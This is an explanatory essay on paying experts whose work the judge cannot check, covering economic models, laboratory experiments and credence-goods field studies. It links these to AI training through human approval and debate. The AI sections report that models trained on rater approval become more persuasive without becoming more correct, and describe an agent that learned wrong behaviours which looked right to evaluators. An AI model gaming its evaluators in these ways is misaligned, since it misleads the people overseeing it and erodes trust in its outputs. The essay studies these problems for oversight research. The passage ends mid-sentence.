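# How to pay experts for correct answers when the judge is not an expert

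## Why paying for approval buys convincing answers

People usually hire an expert because the expert knows more than they do, which also makes it hard for them to judge the expert's answer. Economists have long studied how to pay experts in this situation. Researchers who train AI systems also study it, because they expect to have to grade work they could not have done themselves.

If someone hires a physicist to answer physics questions, shows the answers to a layperson, and pays according to how good they look to the layperson, the physicist can earn the money by working out the right answers. But an answer that merely sounds like physics may earn nearly as much and takes a fraction of the time. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) used this case in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* to introduce their research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They judged that this payment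 scheme encourages lazy and incorrect answers.

The physicist is the *expert*, the person or AI model that answers and is paid or rewarded for it. The layperson is the *judge*, the less knowledgeable person or model whose verdict sets the expert's reward. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of what the judge believes, such as the solutions at the back of a good physics textbook. The layperson's impression doesn't count as ground truth, even when it happens to be right.

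The physicist's wages matter to AI research because developers train many AI models in much the same way. Barnes described the procedure on Filan's (2021) podcast about AI safety research. People judge some of a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their judgements. The first model then undergoes reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, using scores from the reward model. If the human raters mistake a slick answer for a correct one, the reward model learns to make the same mistake, and training makes slick answers more frequent.

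Barnes and colleagues granted that human ratings might work well enough for the models of 2020, but they worried about a model that knows more physics than any of its raters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had already warned in *AI safety via debate* that human judgement can fail as a training signal when a task is too complicated to judge directly. They proposed having two AI models debate each other in front of a human judge.

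This is why it is useful to test payment schemes on human experts. If a scheme reliably gets helpful answers out of physicists while laypeople do the judging, developers can try a similar one on AI models. If no scheme works on physicists, training AI models on open-ended questions will probably run into the same problem. Failure would be stronger evidence than success, because physicists have reputations to protect and most of them dislike lying, so a scheme may appear to work for reasons unrelated to the payments. Filan asked how anyone could know that rules people had failed to exploit were good enough for a powerful AI system, and Barnes did not expect to be able to give strong assurance of that.

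The comparison only concerns knowledge that the expert has or could get with some work. As Barnes pointed out to Filan, a robot that walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what a cliff is has a different problem, which better incentives will not fix.

### What effort costs and what it earns

Suppose the expert receives a payment *w* if the judge approves the answer, and nothing otherwise. The expert can research the question, at a cost *c* in time and trouble, and will then have the correct answer. The judge approves a correct answer with probability *p*. Or the expert can write down a plausible guess, which costs nothing and which the judge approves with probability *q*. Research brings in *wp* − *c* on average and guessing brings in *wq*. An expert who cares only about money therefore does the research only if

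*w*(*p* − *q*) > *c*.

Suppose the expert is paid *w* = $100 if the judge approves the answer, research costs the expert $20, and the judge approves 70% of correct answers and 65% of guesses. Research earns the expert $70 − $20 = $50 on average and guessing earns $65, so the expert guesses. Research earns more than guessing only if 5% of *w* exceeds $20, which requires a payment above $400.

The threshold depends on how much more often the judge approves correct answers than guesses, rather than on the approval rate for correct answers alone. A more generous judge, who approved 90% of correct answers and 85% of guesses, would leave the threshold at $400 because the gap would still be five percentage points. If the gap shrank to one percentage point, the threshold would rise to $2,000.

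The condition is standard. In the University of Oslo's *Moral hazard*, a textbook chapter on hidden effort, the bonus has to be at least the cost of effort divided by the difference that effort makes to the probability of success. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give a slightly more general form, called the incentive compatibility constraint. But in the textbook setting, the employer cannot see effort but can see "success", an outcome the employer values for its own sake, such as high sales. In the physicist's case, the only thing anyone observes is the layperson's approval, which is worth nothing to a payer who wanted correct physics.

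Suppose the payer can find out the truth and pays only for correct answers. A researched answer now earns the money every time. If guesses are right 30% of the time, the threshold falls to $20 divided by 0.7, or about $29. For the same expert and question, paying for a lay judge's approval makes honest work roughly fourteen times as expensive.

Most of that extra money goes to the expert as profit. At a payment just above $400, the payer spends about $280 on average for $20 worth of work. Economists call the $260 surplus an agency rent. In principle the payer could recover it by charging the expert a fee in advance, but the Oslo model sets a minimum on pay, as real contracts usually do, which rules out such a fee. Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, cite economic research in which rents grow as tasks become more complex and opaque. The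 same research suggests that competition can hold rents down, since a payer with several experts to choose from can pick the one whose incentive problem is smallest. This may not help a lay payer much. If experts compete by offering to accept a lower *w*, someone who plans to guess can underbid everyone who plans to work, and a winner who did plan to work has less reason to do so at the lower price.

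In the limiting case where *p* equals *q*, no payment is large enough. Barnes and colleagues mention an AI agent that was learning to act in a three-dimensional simulator while human evaluators watched two-dimensional clips. The agent learned incorrect behaviours that looked like the desired one in the clips. An evaluator who cannot see depth will approve the correct and incorrect behaviours about equally often, so a larger reward for approval does not favour the correct one.

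### When the wrong answer looks better

A correct answer can also be less likely to win approval than a wrong one, if the judge already holds a false belief. A judge who is sure that heavy stones fall faster than light ones will tend to approve an answer that agrees, and to mark down a physicist who explains why, air resistance aside, they fall at the same rate.

Suppose the judge now approves the wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 70% of the time, and research still costs $20. Then *w*(*p* − *q*) is negative whatever the payment. At $100, an expert earns an average of $80 for the wrong answer and $50, after research costs, for the correct one, a difference of $30. At $1,000, the averages are $800 and $680, a difference of $120. A payer who responds to bad answers by raising the bonus therefore makes them more attractive.

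A payer may not notice the problem, because the two situations can occur under the same contract, and the bonus then appears too low when it is already doing harm. In the first example, the approval rates were 70% for correct answers and 65% for guesses. The expert now has one more option. For $30 worth of effort, the expert can polish a wrong answer by choosing the explanation a layperson finds most natural and leaving out the awkward qualifications, which raises its approval rate to 80%. The expert's average earnings, after costs, are then as follows:

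| Payment for approval | Researched correct answer | Plain guess | Polished wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $65 | $50 |
| $300 | $190 | $195 | $210 |
| $500 | $330 | $325 | $370 |

At $100 the expert guesses. The payer calculates that it takes more than $400 to get effort, and raises the payment to $500. Research is now worth more to the expert than guessing, but polishing the answer has been worth more than guessing since the payment passed $200, and it is worth more than research at every payment above $100. The expert therefore responds to the larger bonus by working harder on persuasion.

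Lazy answers and misleading answers are therefore different problems, and you can tell them apart by imagining that research is free. The expert who was guessing to save $20 would then give the correct answer, since $70 is more than $65, but the expert facing a judge who prefers the wrong answer would still give the wrong answer. Cheaper research or a large enough bonus fixes laziness. Misleading answers can be fixed only by changing what the judge approves or whose verdict counts.

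*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that a similar problem arises in firms. When a worker's bonus depends on a supervisor's opinion, the worker has a reason to tell the supervisor what the supervisor already thinks. Because the bonus meant to encourage effort also creates this pressure to conform, a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. In the terms used above, this means setting *w* to zero and paying a flat salary. A flat salary removes the expert's financial reason to flatter the judge, but also the financial reason to do the research. Whether it is the better choice depends on how valuable the expert's honest opinion is without that research.

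A model can drift towards persuasive errors without any plan to deceive, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Researchers have since observed that AI models trained on human approval became more convincing without becoming more correct.

### Making honesty pay best

A payment scheme is *incentive compatible* if each expert earns the most by answering honestly, given how the others behave. With a single expert, there are no others to consider. In the first example, paying $100 is not incentive compatible, but paying $500 is, provided that nobody can polish an answer.

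The clause matters when one expert's pay depends on what another expert does, as in a contest, because each expert's best answer then depends on the others' answers. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Proving that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't prove that experts will be honest, because the same scheme can have other equilibria. For example, lying may also be an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being honest while everyone else lies.

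When the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with whether it will rain tomorrow, there is a well-developed theory of how to pay experts. The obvious method, scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what actually happened, rewards overconfidence. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster, Skylar, who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. An honest forecast scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 on average, but Skylar can raise the average to 0.7 by claiming to be certain of sunshine.

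A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for paying forecasts under which stating one's true probability maximises expected pay. The best known is the Brier rule. For a yes-or-no question, let *r* be the probability of "yes" that the expert reports, and let *y* be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. In the form that *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) gives, the expert's pay is

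1 − (*r* − *y*)².

If the expert's true belief is *b*, the expected pay is 1 − *b*(1 − *b*) − (*r* − *b*)². The report *r* affects only the last term, so expected pay is highest when *r* = *b*. An expert who is 70% confident expects 0.79 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for claiming certainty.

The rule also gives experts a reason to do research. If the maximum payment is $100, an expert who has no idea and honestly reports 50% receives $75, while an expert who finds out the answer receives the full $100. The $25 gain covers the $20 cost of the research, whereas paying for the lay judge's approval at the same scale produced only guesses.

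These results assume that the expert wants to maximise expected pay, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes of scoring rules in general. More importantly, they assume that somebody can fill in *y*. If the payer has no ground truth and enters the layperson's verdict instead, the mathematics still holds, but the expert's best report is an honest estimate of the probability that the layperson will say yes, so the payer gets an accurate forecast of the layperson's opinion.

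### Three conditions for a working institution

Courts and hospitals depend on experts whom most people cannot check, and they do not all collapse into flattery. There is a claim about why, and it came up in connection with Ought, which LessWrong's *Ought* page describes as a non-profit for research on AI alignment. Christiano had written a post asking readers to support Ought with money and work. One reader asked whether the design of incentives for experts was not a problem for practically every institution, with a large scientific literature already behind it. A reply in the discussion held that working institutions basically always rest on at least one of these:

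1. They have experts they already trust, or the person in charge understands the field.
2. Someone they trust can follow the expert's reasoning, given an adequate explanation.
3. They can observe outcomes and see in the end what worked.

Each of the three fixes the problem by changing a different part of the model. A hospital that has a senior surgeon assess the junior ones replaces the lay judge with one for whom *p* is far above *q*. A court that makes an expert witness explain the evidence to a judge and answer questions about it keeps the same judge but tries to widen the gap between *p* and *q*. A company that pays by results bases pay on ground truth, or something close to it, instead of approval.

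The reply was also pessimistic about economics. The writer argued that economists who study contracts between a principal (the one who pays) and an agent (the one who works) usually assume the principal can learn the truth or see the result, perhaps only in part or at some expense, and then work out how best to pay. The writer knew of no work in economics on the case with no external ground truth at all, except negative results used to justify more convenient assumptions.

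Carlier and Davidson offer some support from a related question. They looked for economic models in which the principal is less capable than the agent, consulted several contract theorists, and found two papers. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that the shortage reflects the questions economists have wanted to answer. A typical study of limited rationality concerns a customer who makes mistakes in dealing with a shrewd firm, so only the customer's reasoning is limited. This is suggestive, but a principal who reasons badly is different from one who never learns the truth, since a poor reasoner may still be able to count sales. Prendergast's paper is a partial exception to the pessimism because it studies pay that depends on someone's opinion, but its main result is about what goes wrong, which the reply had allowed for.

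The claim about institutions and the claim about economics can be refuted separately. To refute the first, it would be enough to find one payment scheme under which honest work pays best even though there is no trusted expert, no judge who can follow the reasoning and no observed outcome. Refuting the second would take a body of economic theory that tells a payer who lacks all three what to do. Economists have studied car owners and dental patients, who are often close to this position.

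## Laypeople choosing between an expert and a charlatan

A payer who cannot check an answer can ask a second person and choose between the two. The payer then only has to judge which speaker is more likely to know, which may be easier than working out what is true. Economists have tested how well people do this and calculated how well an ideal reasoner could do it.

In *The Expert and the Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues gave 272 people, most of them students, at the universities of York and Southampton the choice between an expert and a charlatan. The subjects answered eleven multiple-choice questions on economic policy. An answer counted as correct if at least 70% of the academic economists in a survey had picked it. Two computer programs, labelled Adviser X and Adviser M, answered the same questions. One, the Expert, was right 85% of the time (70% in some sessions). The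 other, the Charlatan, always gave the answer most popular with 73 Greek volunteers in a pilot study. That answer was correct for six of the eleven questions.

The experiment had three stages:

1. The subjects answered each question themselves and then saw what both advisers answered. They earned 4 points for each correct answer, at five pence a point.
2. With all the answers in front of them, they chose one adviser to answer the whole questionnaire on their behalf, at 16 points for each correct answer.
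3. They went through the questions once more with their adviser answering, at 8 points each. This time they learned the correct answer after every question and could switch advisers.

The researchers told one group only how accurate the two advisers were. They told a second group how each adviser arrived at its answers, including that, on average, 63% of the Greek volunteers had chosen the Charlatan's answers. In the second group, 70 people played for points with no cash value.

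| | Told only the advisers' accuracy (69 people) | Also told how the advisers chose (203 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects' own answers that were correct | 47% | 43% |
| Chose the Expert before feedback | 15% | 28% |
| Chose the Expert for the last question, after feedback | 46% | 52% |

Choosing at random would have found the Expert half the time. Explaining the Charlatan's method may have helped a little, but the difference between 15% and 28% is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

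The first group's mistake is understandable. If you know only that one adviser is more accurate than the other, and you do better than chance yourself, it is reasonable to pick the one who agrees with you more often. The second group had enough information to see why this rule would fail. A subject who gets 47% of the four-option questions right agrees with the Expert 43% of the time, either because both are right (0.47 × 0.85) or because both make the same mistake (0.53 × 0.15 ÷ 3). That subject agrees with the Charlatan about 63% of the time, so the adviser who agrees more is probably the Charlatan, and the subject should pick the other one. More agreement points to the Expert only for someone who gets more than about 72% of the questions right. Yet of the 99 people in the second group who believed they had six or fewer correct answers and who agreed more with the Charlatan, 76 chose the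 Charlatan.

In the third stage, subjects saw which answers turned out to be right, a kind of feedback many working institutions rely on. This helped, but only slowly. By the end, an ideal reasoner would have chosen the Expert 70% to 75% of the time, and not always, because in some sessions the Charlatan happened to score at least as well. Even in the sessions where the Expert had the better record, only about 60% of subjects chose the Expert. Alysandratos and colleagues could predict about 85% of the choices by assuming that people count each adviser's correct answers but give a head start to the adviser they picked first. They estimated the head start at about six questions, which is hard to make up when there are only eleven questions.

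In the better-informed group, subjects chose the Expert 28% of the time and the Charlatan 72%. If these choices had set the advisers' pay, honest advisers would have earned less than those who gave popular answers, and a larger prize would have widened the gap. However, the advisers gave no reasons and had no credentials, and economics may favour charlatans more than most subjects do because many of its accepted answers are counterintuitive.

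### A model in which honesty pays

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who must pick one of two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing about it. The speakers know which of them is the expert, but the judge considers both equally likely to be. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the speakers each name a number at the same time. The judge also sees a private signal equal to the truth plus an error, which is equally likely to take any value between −*e* and *e*. The judge wants to pick the expert, and each speaker wants only to be picked.

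Suppose the judge's signal is 0.6 and can be off by at most *e* = 0.2. The truth must lie between 0.4 and 0.8, so the judge can reject anyone who names a number outside that range. If the truth is 0.5, an honest expert says 0.5 and passes. A quack who says −0.3 fails, but one who says 0.7 also passes, and the judge then has to choose between two plausible speakers.

This game has an equilibrium in which the expert tells the truth and the quack names a random number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. If only one speaker passes the check, the judge picks that speaker. If both pass, the judge favours the one whose number is further from 0. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other equilibrium lets the judge find the expert more often.

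The judge's plausible range is 0.4 wide on a scale that is 2 long, so a random number lands inside it about 20% of the time. The exact figure is *e* − *e*²/3, or 18.7%, because the range sometimes extends past the end of the scale. When both speakers pass, each is equally likely to be the expert, so the judge picks the quack half the time and is wrong in 9.3% of all cases.

**Why the quack copies the distribution of true answers.** An honest expert's numbers are spread evenly over the scale because the true answers are. If the quack's numbers are spread the same way, the judge learns nothing more from a number that passes the check about who named it. The quack's chance of being picked would fall from 9.3% to 8.7% if the quack stayed between −0.5 and 0.5, where every number has the full 20% chance of passing, and the judge knew this. The judge could then conclude that anyone who named a number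 outside that range was the expert.

**Ties must go to the more extreme speaker.** The number 0 passes the check 20% of the time, but 1 passes only 10% of the time because it can be close to the truth only from one side. If the judge tossed a coin whenever both speakers passed, the quack would win 10% of the time by saying 0 and 5% by saying 1, and would stop naming extreme numbers. To keep the quack indifferent between the two, a quack who passes must win 93% of the time after saying 1 and 47% after saying 0, which makes the overall chance of winning 9.3% either way. Favouring the extreme speaker doesn't make the judge any less likely to pick the expert, because in a tie both speakers are equally likely to be the expert.

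**Why the expert tells the truth.** Suppose the truth is 0. An honest expert always passes. The quack fails 80% of the time, and the expert is picked automatically. In the other 20% of cases both pass, and the tie rule selects the expert in a little under half of them, or 9.3% of all cases. An honest expert is therefore picked 89.3% of the time.

The expert could say 0.3 instead, hoping that a more extreme number would win more ties. But the judge's signal lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and 0.3 passes only if the signal is at least 0.1, which happens a quarter of the time. No other lie does better than the truth either. When the quack fails, an honest expert already wins, so lying can't help. When the quack passes, a lying expert can win only through a tie, which requires the signal to be within 0.2 of the truth, the lie and the quack's number. A quack who told the same lie against an honest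 expert would need the signal to be within 0.2 of only the truth and the lie, and the tie rule keeps that quack's chance of winning at 9.3% whatever the number. A lying expert therefore wins through ties at most 9.3% of the time, and an honest expert already wins that often through ties.

The expert has this reason to be honest however little the judge knows, but the judge's knowledge determines how often the judge is right. If *e* is 1, the quack passes two-thirds of the time and the judge errs a third of the time. There are also worse equilibria. In one, both speakers say things unrelated to the truth and the judge picks at random. Neither speaker gains by becoming informative alone, because the judge ignores what they both say.

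### Why a longer debate does not help

Hörner and Onuchic prove that the judge cannot improve on the 9.3% by announcing a selection rule in advance or by letting the speakers debate at length.

Announcing a rule in advance doesn't help the judge. Once the expert is honest, the judge and the quack have exactly opposed interests, because the judge is right whenever the quack loses. In such a game, a player who already chooses as well as possible gains nothing by committing to a choice beforehand.

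A debate fails because the quack can imitate an expert for as long as it lasts. The quack picks a random number at the start and then says whatever an expert who had seen that number would say. If the judge's signal fits both speakers' numbers, the judge cannot tell them apart from the debate. If *e* is below 0.25, the judge does worse when one speaker answers after hearing the other than when both answer at once, in every equilibrium with an honest expert. This is presumably because a quack who speaks second can stay close to what the expert said.

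The proof requires the speakers' messages to be what economists call cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to send and the judge can compare them only with the private signal. An expert in this model cannot show a calculation or point to a source, so the result does not cover debates in which the judge can check individual steps of an argument. The judge also has to pick one of the speakers and cannot pay or fine them. Hörner and Onuchic note that a judge who could refuse both speakers, and could commit to a rule for doing so, could find out which one was the expert, since both speakers know.

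The model also takes expertise as given. Nobody decides whether to do the research, so the model leaves out the cost *c* from the physicist's case and can't be used to work out how large a prize would make research worthwhile. Even if the prize led both speakers to do the research, the tie rule wouldn't keep them honest. Suppose that both know the truth is 0.9 and *e* is 0.2. If both say 0.9, each wins half the time. Under one of the tie rules that Hörner and Onuchic construct, an expert who says 0.91 instead still passes the check 97.5% of the time, and then beats the slightly less extreme speaker 90% of the time. Exaggerating raises that expert's chance of winning from 50% to about 88%. Favouring extreme answers therefore protects honesty only when the judge is right to believe that one of the two speakers is a quack.

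This limits the main application that Hörner and Onuchic have in mind, which is training AI chatbots by having people compare two answers and reward the better one. In their version, one chatbot has the data needed to answer the question and the other has to make something up. Rewarding the preferred answer can keep the informed chatbot truthful, and all the invented answers then come from the uninformed one. This result doesn't cover comparisons between two chatbots that both know the answer.

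The last assumption is that the judge's error never exceeds a known bound *e*, so an honest expert never fails the check. If *e* were really 0.4 but the judge believed it was 0.2, the judge would sometimes confidently reject the expert and accept the quack. Hörner and Onuchic can allow errors of any size, as long as the judge knows how likely each size is. The expert still tells the truth in that case, although the quack favours moderate numbers. Either way, the judge needs an accurate idea of how wrong their own impression might be.

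### Slanting towards what the judge already believes

Earlier economic theory was less optimistic about experts who want to look knowledgeable. In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen study a lone expert whose reputation depends on the expert's report and what turned out to be true. They find that the expert typically does not want to report honestly and can credibly convey only part of what they know. In their earlier paper *Professional Advice* (1999), they show that an adviser with finely graded information can convey at most two messages, such as "up" or "down", but not how strongly the evidence points either way.

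An adviser who wants to seem well informed may repeat what the listener already believes. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, but an adviser has private evidence, of a kind that is right 70% of the time, that it will stay dry. Taking both into account, the adviser still puts the chance of rain at 79%. Reporting that the evidence points to a dry day would probably make the adviser look mistaken tomorrow, so the adviser predicts rain and the listener never learns about the evidence. The problem resembles that of a worker who tells a supervisor what the supervisor already thinks. It arises here even though the truth comes out the next day, because the adviser is rewarded for seeming accurate. A proper scoring rule would have given the adviser a reason to report 79%.

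In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory. As it predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and there was therefore less of a shared expectation to lean towards. They also reported more truthfully when evaluators expected honesty. However, some of their behavior did not fit the standard theory.

Hörner and Onuchic attribute the difference between the two results to how the judge hands out the reward. In the older model, the expert's reward is the listener's opinion of the expert. Two speakers who look equally credible must then receive the same reward, which amounts to breaking ties with a coin toss, and this drives the quack towards moderate numbers. A judge who has to choose one speaker can treat two equally credible speakers differently, in a way that makes moderate answers less attractive. A second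 speaker may not be essential, since Hörner and Onuchic also find honest equilibria when a judge chooses between a single speaker and a fixed alternative.

Another difference is that the adviser in the weather example has uncertain evidence, while the expert in the main version of the newer model knows the truth. Hörner and Onuchic show that an expert with imperfect information can still be honest if the quack has only a degraded copy of the same information. Their proof does not apply to two speakers with independent evidence, which fairly describes two doctors who have each run their own tests.

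Slanting can also return in the newer model if one speaker has a better reputation. Suppose *e* is 0.2 and the judge starts 60% confident that the first speaker is the expert. If that speaker is the quack, they name only numbers between −0.67 and 0.67, relying on their reputation and avoiding claims that might look implausible. A less trusted quack still uses the whole scale.

### Why the subjects did worse than the model's judge

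In the model, the judge identifies the expert 91% of the time when the error *e* is 0.2, and at least two-thirds of the time for any *e* up to 1. The better-informed subjects in the experiment identified the expert 28% of the time, so a lack of knowledge cannot fully explain their poor performance.

This is partly because the Charlatan in the experiment was more likely to fool a judge than the quack in the model. The quack knows which answers are plausible in general but cannot tell which way the judge's private signal is wrong. The Charlatan gave the answers that laypeople tend to give, and so tended to be wrong where the subjects were wrong. In the model, a number that fits the judge's signal is evidence that the speaker is an expert, but in the experiment, agreement with a typical subject was evidence that the adviser was not. A quack who could see the judge's signal would pass the check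 every time, and the judge could do no better than toss a coin. The subjects did worse than that because they treated agreement as evidence of expertise.

Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) tried to find out why in a follow-up experiment, reported in *‘Identify the Expert’*. They recruited 600 people, representative of England and Wales by age and sex, and asked them ten questions with two options each. The Expert was now always right. Its rival again gave the popular answers, four of which were right. Choosing the Expert paid £3.15 and choosing the rival paid £1.05. All participants knew how the advisers worked. Of those who received no further help, 32.5% chose the Expert.

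Misplaced confidence misled these people. On the hardest question, two-thirds of all participants answered wrongly while reporting that they were at least 70% sure. When the researchers entered each person's answers and stated confidence into a formula for ideal reasoning, the formula picked the Expert for only 57 of the 200 people in this group. Better logic would not have helped most of them, because they were wrong about how reliable their own opinions were (*e* in the model).

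The researchers then told a second group of 200 how many questions they had answered correctly. The Expert was always correct, so someone who got five questions right must have agreed with the Expert on exactly five. If one adviser agreed with them five times and the other seven, the first was the Expert. Participants could therefore identify the Expert just by counting whenever the two advisers' totals differed. The share who chose the Expert rose to 42%, so overconfidence was part of the problem. But even among the people who could have identified the Expert by counting, only 46% chose the Expert.

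Pride does not seem to explain the rest. A third group saw another person's answers and score, so they had no opinions of their own at stake, but only 34% of them chose the Expert. Most people in all three groups picked the adviser whose answers matched more of those on the screen. Unlike the model's judge, most participants apparently did not reason from how each speaker behaves, even when the researchers had described that behaviour to them.

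The simple rule worked well for the participants who needed an expert least. Of those who had answered at least eight of the ten questions correctly, between 80% and 100% found the Expert.

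## Repairs and dental treatment that customers cannot judge

Car owners and dental patients usually ask one expert what is wrong and pay the same expert to fix it, rather than choosing between two rival answers. Economists call such services *credence goods*, because the buyer cannot judge their quality even after receiving them. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with repairs as a typical example. If a garage replaces the engine and the car runs again, the driver doesn't know whether topping up the oil would have been enough.

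Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, brought the scattered models of these markets into a single one. They distinguish three ways for an expert to cheat:

- **Undertreatment:** the customer needs an expensive repair and gets a cheap one, which doesn't fix the problem.
- **Overtreatment:** the customer needs a cheap repair and gets an expensive one.
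- **Overcharging:** the expert does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one.

Customers can notice undertreatment, because the car still doesn't work. After overtreatment or overcharging, the car works and the bill looks plausible. Overtreatment wastes parts and labour, while overcharging only moves money from the customer to the expert, unless people put off repairs for fear of it.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. One would expect this gap if surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to patients who can judge the advice, although doctors' families may also differ in health from other people.

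### Which prices make honesty pay

Suppose half of all broken-down cars need a cheap repair, which costs the garage $20, and half need an expensive one, which costs $60. The expensive repair fixes either fault. A working car is worth $100 to its owner and a broken one nothing. The garage can see which fault the car has, and the owner has to accept whatever repair the garage recommends.

Suppose also that the owner can check which repair the garage did, perhaps by asking for the old parts, but has no claim against the garage if the car still doesn't run. The garage can't bill for work it didn't do, so it picks the repair with the larger margin (price minus cost).

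| Price of cheap repair | Price of expensive repair | Margins | What the garage does | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $80 | $40 and $20 | Always the cheap repair | −$10 |
| $40 | $90 | $20 and $30 | Always the expensive repair | $10 |
| $60 | $100 | $40 and $40 | The repair the car needs | $20 |

When the margins are equal, the garage earns the same from either repair, so honesty is no more profitable than cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an expert who is indifferent between the two does the right thing.

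A garage would choose such prices by itself if its customers knew its costs and could work out which repairs its prices would lead it to do. Customers who expect the cheap repair every time will pay at most $50 for an even chance of a working car, which leaves the garage $30. Customers who expect the expensive repair every time will pay $100, which leaves $40. With equal margins, they will pay $100 on average for repairs that cost an average of $40, which leaves $60. A garage without competitors therefore earns most by setting equal margins. Competition drives both margins down to zero, but they stay equal.

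Suppose instead that the garage is liable for the result, so the owner cannot verify the work but pays only if the car runs. The garage will always bill for the more expensive repair. Owners expect this, so the price list amounts to a single flat price. Because the bill is the same either way, the garage does the cheapest repair that works, which is the one the car needs. Under competition the flat price is $40.

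In theory, therefore, either verifiability with equal margins or liability with a flat price is enough. If the owner has both protections, the margin on the expensive repair only has to be no larger than the margin on the cheap one. If the owner has neither, the garage does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one. Owners who foresee this will pay no more than the cheap repair is worth to them, or stay away.

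Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave out the effort of diagnosis, which was the main cost in the physicist's case. If effort does matter, liability has an advantage. Suppose finding the fault takes $5 worth of work. A garage with equal margins of $40 on both repairs saves $5 by guessing. A liable garage that guesses has to do the expensive repair every time to be safe, which costs it $60. Finding the fault first lowers its average repair cost to $40, so the work is worth doing.

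### A laboratory test of the two remedies

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory on 936 students. Half played sellers and half played customers, for 16 rounds. The numbers had the same proportions as in the example. The two treatments cost the seller 2 and 6 points, a successful treatment was worth 10 points to the customer, and half the customers needed the expensive one. The seller posted two prices, and the customer decided whether to buy. The seller then learned what the customer needed, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices. A seller or customer who did not trade received 1.6 points.

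In some groups the rules required sellers to provide a treatment that worked (liability), to charge for the treatment they had provided (verifiability), or both. Dulleck and colleagues also varied whether customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds and whether they could choose among four sellers, giving sixteen combinations. The table shows the results for groups in which customers could do neither.

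| | No protection | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of customers who needed the expensive treatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overcharging of customers who needed the cheap treatment | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |

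In theory, no one should have traded without protection, and either liability or verifiability should have achieved all the possible gains from trade. Liability came close, but verifiability made no significant difference to trade or to the gains from it. Overtreatment was rare everywhere, at 6% or less.

Verifiability failed partly because sellers didn't set equal margins. About 95% of their price pairs made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most popular pair, 6 and 8 points, gave the seller a margin of 4 points on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. This pair looks fair because an honest seller and the customer would each gain 3 points on average.

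Equal margins did not guarantee honesty either. Sellers chose them only about 4% of the time, and then gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the customers who needed the cheap one. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that many sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8 points, a seller earns 2 points from either treatment, while a customer with a minor problem gains 6 points from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. A seller who resents the difference can remove it by providing the expensive treatment, without earning any less. When an expert's pay doesn't depend on the answer, even a weak motive of another kind can determine which answer the expert gives.

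Some sellers had better motives. Among those under no obligation at all, 27% provided the right treatment in every round.

Liability worked even though sellers inflated three-quarters of their bills for the cheap treatment. The two prices were usually close together, so overcharging cost customers little. But the experiment's rules made undertreatment impossible, which no court or guarantee can do. The result is therefore good evidence that the other two kinds of cheating do limited damage once undertreatment is gone, but little evidence about how to get rid of it. Customers also paid somewhat more for the protection, an average of 7.8 points compared with 7.1.

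Reputation and competition were poor substitutes. In groups without protection, customers who could recognise sellers bought more often (63%) and the rate of overcharging fell to 62%, but undertreatment was no rarer, at 56%. When customers could choose among sellers, prices fell by about 2 points and 73% of customers bought, but the groups achieved only 13% of the possible gains. Reputation may have had little effect because customers who needed only the cheap treatment were satisfied either way and could not find out whether the seller was honest. Combining verifiability, reputation and competition gave the best result without liability, 46% of the possible gains.

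### Undercover customers

German and Austrian economists took computers to 61 repair shops in Austria, as Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) reports. Every computer had the same fault, a defective memory module the researchers had installed, and every customer followed the same script, except that half said the repair was insured. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and over 80% higher with it. Shops mainly replaced more parts than necessary and billed for more labor.

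All the customers could see whether the computer worked afterwards, so they had some protection against undertreatment. They differed in how much they seemed to care about the price. In a survey, repair shops mostly explained the higher bills by saying that insured customers worry less about costs. A payer who leaves the judging to someone with no stake in the cost can expect higher bills too.

In the second experiment, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (*Health Services as Credence Goods*, 2017) sent one healthy-looking patient in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had a small patch of decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Swiss treatment guidelines advise against a filling for such decay, and the researchers consulted four dentists, who independently agreed. The patient brought the same X-ray to every appointment and asked for a diagnosis and, if the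 dentist proposed treatment, a cost estimate.

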